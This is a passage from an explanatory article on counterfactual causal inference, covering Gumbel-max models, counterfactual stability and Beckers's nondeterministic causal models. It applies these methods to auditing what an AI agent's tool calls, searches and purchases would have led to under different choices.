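A program can produce these outcomes by drawing a number between 0 and 1. It assigns each outcome an interval whose length equals its probability, and returns the outcome whose interval contains the number. Suppose the recorded outcome was 2. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, a range that belongs to outcome 3 under the alternative action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the number must have been in the same range, but that range belongs to outcome 4 under the alternative action. The order therefore determines what would have happened, even though it doesn't affect any probability an investigator could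 measure.

### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag found outcome 3 a strange answer, because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. They proposed a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude such answers. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ under the recorded action and $p'_i$ its probability under the alternative. If $i$ happened, a different outcome $j$ could have happened in its place only if

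$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

The ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the condition allows only outcome 4 or a repeat of outcome 2. For the two requests, the ratios for success and failure are both 1, so stability implies that B would have failed.

When there are only two outcomes, the condition implies that a change that raises the success rate never turns a success into a failure. The condition therefore always gives the lowest figure in the ranges above, such as 20 per cent when A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and B succeeds 60 per cent.

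With more outcomes, stability can leave several answers open, so Oberst and Sontag also chose a specific mechanism, the Gumbel-max model. It draws a number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 for each outcome, converts it to $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$, and returns the outcome with the highest score:

$$Y = \arg\max_j\,(\log p_j + g_j).$$

This reproduces any set of probabilities exactly. To answer a question about a recorded run, the investigator draws many sets of $g$ values, keeps those that lead to the recorded outcome, replaces the old probabilities with the new ones, and counts the results. For example, suppose one set has $g$ = 0.9 for failure and 0.2 for success. Request A has a log-probability of −0.69 for both, so the scores are 0.21 and −0.49 and the request fails, as B would. If B instead had an 80 per cent chance of success, the scores would be −0.71 for failure and −0.02 for success, and B would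 succeed. It would succeed in 60 per cent of all the sets that fit the record.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) applied this to whole sequences of actions in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. Their algorithm takes a recorded sequence and searches for the best alternative that differs in at most $k$ actions. They tested it on synthetic data and on data from cognitive behavioural therapy. An investigator might want to use it to find which two tool calls, if changed, would have saved a failed run, but the method needs a small, fixed set of states with known probabilities of moving between them. An agent's state includes everything it has read, so it would have to be drastically simplified.

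Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish the Gumbel-max model from other mechanisms with the same probabilities. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) therefore gives a range of probabilities across all the causal models that fit the data. Without further assumptions, the range for a step is often 0 to 1, and the uncertainty compounds over several steps, so the method adds two assumptions to narrow the range.

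The probabilities are uncertain too. If A and B each succeed in 10 of 20 reruns, each true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, and stability would then allow any answer from 0 to 57 per cent. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) gives conservative limits for the Gumbel-max model when investigators know only ranges for the probabilities.

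A gap in the model can be worse than a small sample. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Oberst and Sontag deliberately left blood sugar and diabetes out of the model. About 10 per cent of the 1,000 simulated patients died but, according to the method, would most likely have lived under a new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag present the method as a way to choose cases for experts to review, which is safer than treating its answers as findings.

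### Treating the chance as real

All of these methods assume that some hidden quantity had already fixed what B would have done. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) rejects this assumption. Its example is an untreated patient who does not recover, when treatment works only sometimes. A deterministic model must include a hidden fact that determines whether the patient would have recovered with treatment. A nondeterministic causal model lets a step have several possible results even when all of its inputs are fixed.

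To reason about a recorded run, Beckers keeps what actually happened and leaves everything else as uncertain as before:

- For the inputs that a step actually received, the recorded result becomes certain.
- For any other inputs, the step keeps its original probabilities.

The agent sent A, and the reservation failed. If the agent had sent B, the reservation would have had a one-half chance of succeeding.

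Under Beckers's rule, a step whose inputs stay the same keeps its recorded result, even if that result was random. This solves a problem in Mahale's chain of four steps, where rerunning with new random draws gave a useless step the same score as the retrieval step. Changing the useless step alters no other step's inputs, so that step has zero effect. The investigator doesn't need to recover the original random numbers.

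Language models are a special case because each token depends on all the text before it. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, proves that, on this reading, nothing in the original output needs to be held fixed once the prompt changes. An investigator can therefore find out what a hosted model would have written by running it on the new prompt, without access to its sampling code.

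This suggests a way to rerun an agent after a change, such as an edit to a price list. The model calls that follow the edit are made again. If the new run makes a tool call with the same arguments, and the tool is in the same state as before, the recorded result can be reused. Any other tool call needs a new result.

Beckers's answer of one half assumes that the request influences the result. With a shared coin, the request has no influence, so changing it leaves the service's relevant inputs as they were, and the recorded failure stands. Reruns can't show whether the request influences the result, so an investigator would need the service's code or documentation to find out. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) makes a similar point with two treatments that each work sometimes. A list of the possible results under each treatment is equally consistent with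 the choice of treatment having no influence.

### "Would" and "might"

In a nondeterministic model, an outcome can depend on an event in two senses, which are the same in deterministic models. It depends on the event in the "would" sense if some alternative to the event would certainly have led to a different outcome, and in the "might" sense if some alternative could have led to one. With separate coins, the failed reservation depends on request A only in the "might" sense, because B might have succeeded or failed.

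In the order example, the check's verdict depends on the price in the "would" sense, because at 35 euros the code always returns "within limit". The refusal in the final message depends on the price only in the "might" sense, because the model samples its words and could misreport the verdict, however rarely. For a whole agent run, "would" is usually too strict. "Might" is too weak to be much use, since it covers a one-in-a-million chance as well as a near certainty, so an auditor also needs the probability.

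The order of events matters too. In one of Beckers's cases, doctors give a patient an unusual treatment and the patient does not recover, so the treatment's failure is a fact. In another, the patient does not recover after the usual treatment, and the doctors ask about the unusual one, which might have worked. Likewise, if an investigator sends B today and it fails, that does not show that B would have failed in the recorded run.

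### Whether stability biases explanations

Beckers's main objection to stability is that it makes counterfactual explanations harder to find. Such an explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have led to a clearly different output, but stability favours the output that actually occurred.

His extreme example is a step that returns a number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely whatever the input. Suppose it returned 1. Under stability, it would certainly have returned 1 for a different input too. If the draws are separate, the chance of that is one in a thousand.

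The vague order is a milder case. The model wrote quantity 3, as it does 80 per cent of the time; the other 20 per cent of the time it writes 2. Suppose a slight rewording would make the two quantities equally likely. With a fresh draw, the reworded request would have led to 2 with probability 0.5. Under stability, the probability is (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. An auditor who accepts a change as an explanation only if it would have altered the outcome at least half of the time would therefore accept the rewording with a fresh draw but reject it under stability.

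Beckers also shows that the Gumbel-max model can change probabilities in ways that stability doesn't require. In an example with three outcomes, the recorded one becomes impossible after the change, and the other two have new probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. A fresh draw with those probabilities already satisfies stability, but the Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65. He accepts that stability is useful for some purposes, such as comparing language models with fewer samples.

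The objection that stability is a bias is convincing if the draws are independent. But if the service uses a shared random draw, drawing again exaggerates the chance of a different outcome. The objection treats independence as the default, and test results don't favor either independent or shared draws.

### Conditions that affect both requests

Beckers's method requires a causally complete model, which includes every factor that influences each step. Tools often depend on hidden conditions. Suppose the reservation service is busy half of the time. Either request succeeds 20 per cent of the time when the service is busy and 80 per cent when it is quiet. Each request still succeeds half of the time overall.

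The failure of A is now evidence that the service was busy. The probability of this is 0.8, so even with a separate draw for B, its chance of success would have been

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32.$$

An investigator who didn't know about the busy periods would have answered 50 per cent. If the service had logged its load, the answer would be 20 per cent for a busy moment and 80 per cent for a quiet one.

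Watson and Beckers study this situation for a cause and an effect that each have two values. When hidden conditions may be present, they can generally give only a range. They also prove that, without further assumptions, deterministic and nondeterministic models allow exactly the same range. Treating chance as real therefore doesn't narrow the answer by itself, but it does allow milder assumptions than a deterministic model can express. For two requests that each succeed half of the time, with a choice of request that is unrelated to the hidden conditions, the results are:

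| Assumption | Chance that B would have succeeded, given that A failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% |
| No hidden condition puts either request's chance of success below 10% or above 90% | 18 to 82% |
| Under every hidden condition, B is at least as likely to succeed as A | 0 to 50% |
| B never fails when A would have succeeded | 0% |
| There are no hidden conditions, and the result depends on the request | 50% |

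In a partly simulated test on census data, Watson and Beckers narrowed the ranges by about 80 per cent using an assumption like the one in the second row, set to its true value. But if the assumed limits are wrong, the range may not contain the true answer. The data can rule out some limits but can't confirm that the remaining ones are right.

### A simulator, a search engine and a busy website

A seeded simulator is the easiest tool to handle. If someone logged the seed and kept the code, the investigator can restart the simulator with that seed and send B. The result is a definite yes or no, and Pearl's and Beckers's approaches give the same answer, even if the code uses separate random numbers for the two requests, because the seed determines both. The investigator has to restore the position in the random stream as well as the seed. If B uses more random numbers than A, later steps will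 receive different numbers unless each call has its own stream.

If nobody logged the seed but the code is available, the investigator can try every possible seed. With 1,000 seeds, about 500 would make A fail. The share of those 500 that make B succeed is the probability that B would have succeeded, and calculating it doesn't require the Gumbel-max assumption. Each further random result in the record rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so ten such results may leave only one.

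Beckers doubts that this literal answer is always useful. Suppose the program takes its seed from the clock. The answer to "what if the agent had sent B?" could then depend on whether it sent B on Tuesday or Wednesday, though the day has nothing to do with the request. He therefore prefers to treat a language model's sampling as true chance, even though a computer generates it by fixed rules. This suits an engineer who wants to know how the agent tends to behave, but an auditor who must say what would have happened to one customer has more reason to use the seed.

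A search engine's results may depend on which copy of the index handled the query and when the operator last updated it. In the example of the outdated price list, suppose the agent's query returns last year's list 60 per cent of the time and this year's otherwise, while a query that includes the year returns this year's list 70 per cent of the time. Given that the recorded search returned last year's list, the probability that the better query would have found this year's is between 50 and 100 per cent. Assuming stability gives 50 per cent, and assuming a fresh draw gives 70 per cent.

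The fresh draw assumes that it doesn't matter which copy of the index the query reached. If some copies lacked the new list, the recorded failure suggests that the query reached one of them, so a better query would have been less likely to help. Rates from today's index may also differ from those on the day of the run.

On a website with other users, the outcome also depends on what those users do. Suppose the agent tried to buy the last unit of an item and another customer got it first. According to the site's log, the other customer paid at 10:00:03 and the agent's request arrived at 10:00:05. If the request would have arrived at 10:00:01 with a shorter checkout, the agent would have got the unit, provided the other customer's behaviour didn't depend on the agent's. Beckers's rule makes that condition exact. Users who would have seen the same pages keep their recorded actions, while those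 who would have seen something different, such as "out of stock", have their actions sampled again.

Such a draw is hard to make because an investigator can't return the customer to an earlier state. The Gumbel-max model doesn't solve this problem, since it also needs the probability of each possible response. An investigator would have to estimate these probabilities from other customers, who may have behaved differently.

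### What a better record could settle

Some of these questions are open only because nobody saved the relevant information. With a shared coin, for example, the service tossed the coin that would have decided B's outcome, and a log could have kept the result. Other questions are about an event that never took place, such as the toss of B's coin when there are separate physical coins, so no log could contain the result.

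| What the investigator doesn't know | Could a record have settled it? |
|---|---|
| The simulator's seed | Yes, together with the code |
| Which copy of the index handled a search | Largely, if the operator kept that copy |
| How busy the service was | Partly, because some chance remains under each load |
| The result of a physical random draw that never happened | No |
| A supplier's reply to an email that the agent never sent | No |

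Operators can also make a question answerable by preparing before the run. Beckers discusses two research groups that switch a language model to Gumbel-max sampling and store the random numbers. For such a run, there is a definite answer to what the model would have written for another prompt. But that answer depends partly on the operator's choice of mechanism, just as the answer in Oberst and Sontag's example depended partly on the order of the stretches.

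There may not always be a hidden variable to record. Beckers (2025) argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that chance can appear even in a deterministic world. Suppose the finest possible description of a machine has many states, and a model records only whether the machine was in one particular state. The machine's later behaviour would look random to anyone using the model. An extra independent variable could make the model deterministic only by dividing that particular state into finer ones, and by assumption there are none. Recording the full state would solve this, but Beckers replies that nobody has a general rule for choosing the right variables. For a company's own software, though, an engineer can often log the missing state, so the argument matters less there than for people or markets.

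Researchers still disagree about how to report the remaining cases. In Pearl's framework, the question about B always has a true answer, even if nobody can discover it, so an auditor who knows only that both requests succeed half of the time should report a probability range of 0 to 100 per cent. The statistician Philip Dawid considers such questions meaningless where no real hidden variable exists, and would have the auditor report only the two success rates. Beckers would have the auditor report one half if the request influences the result and no hidden condition affects the result.
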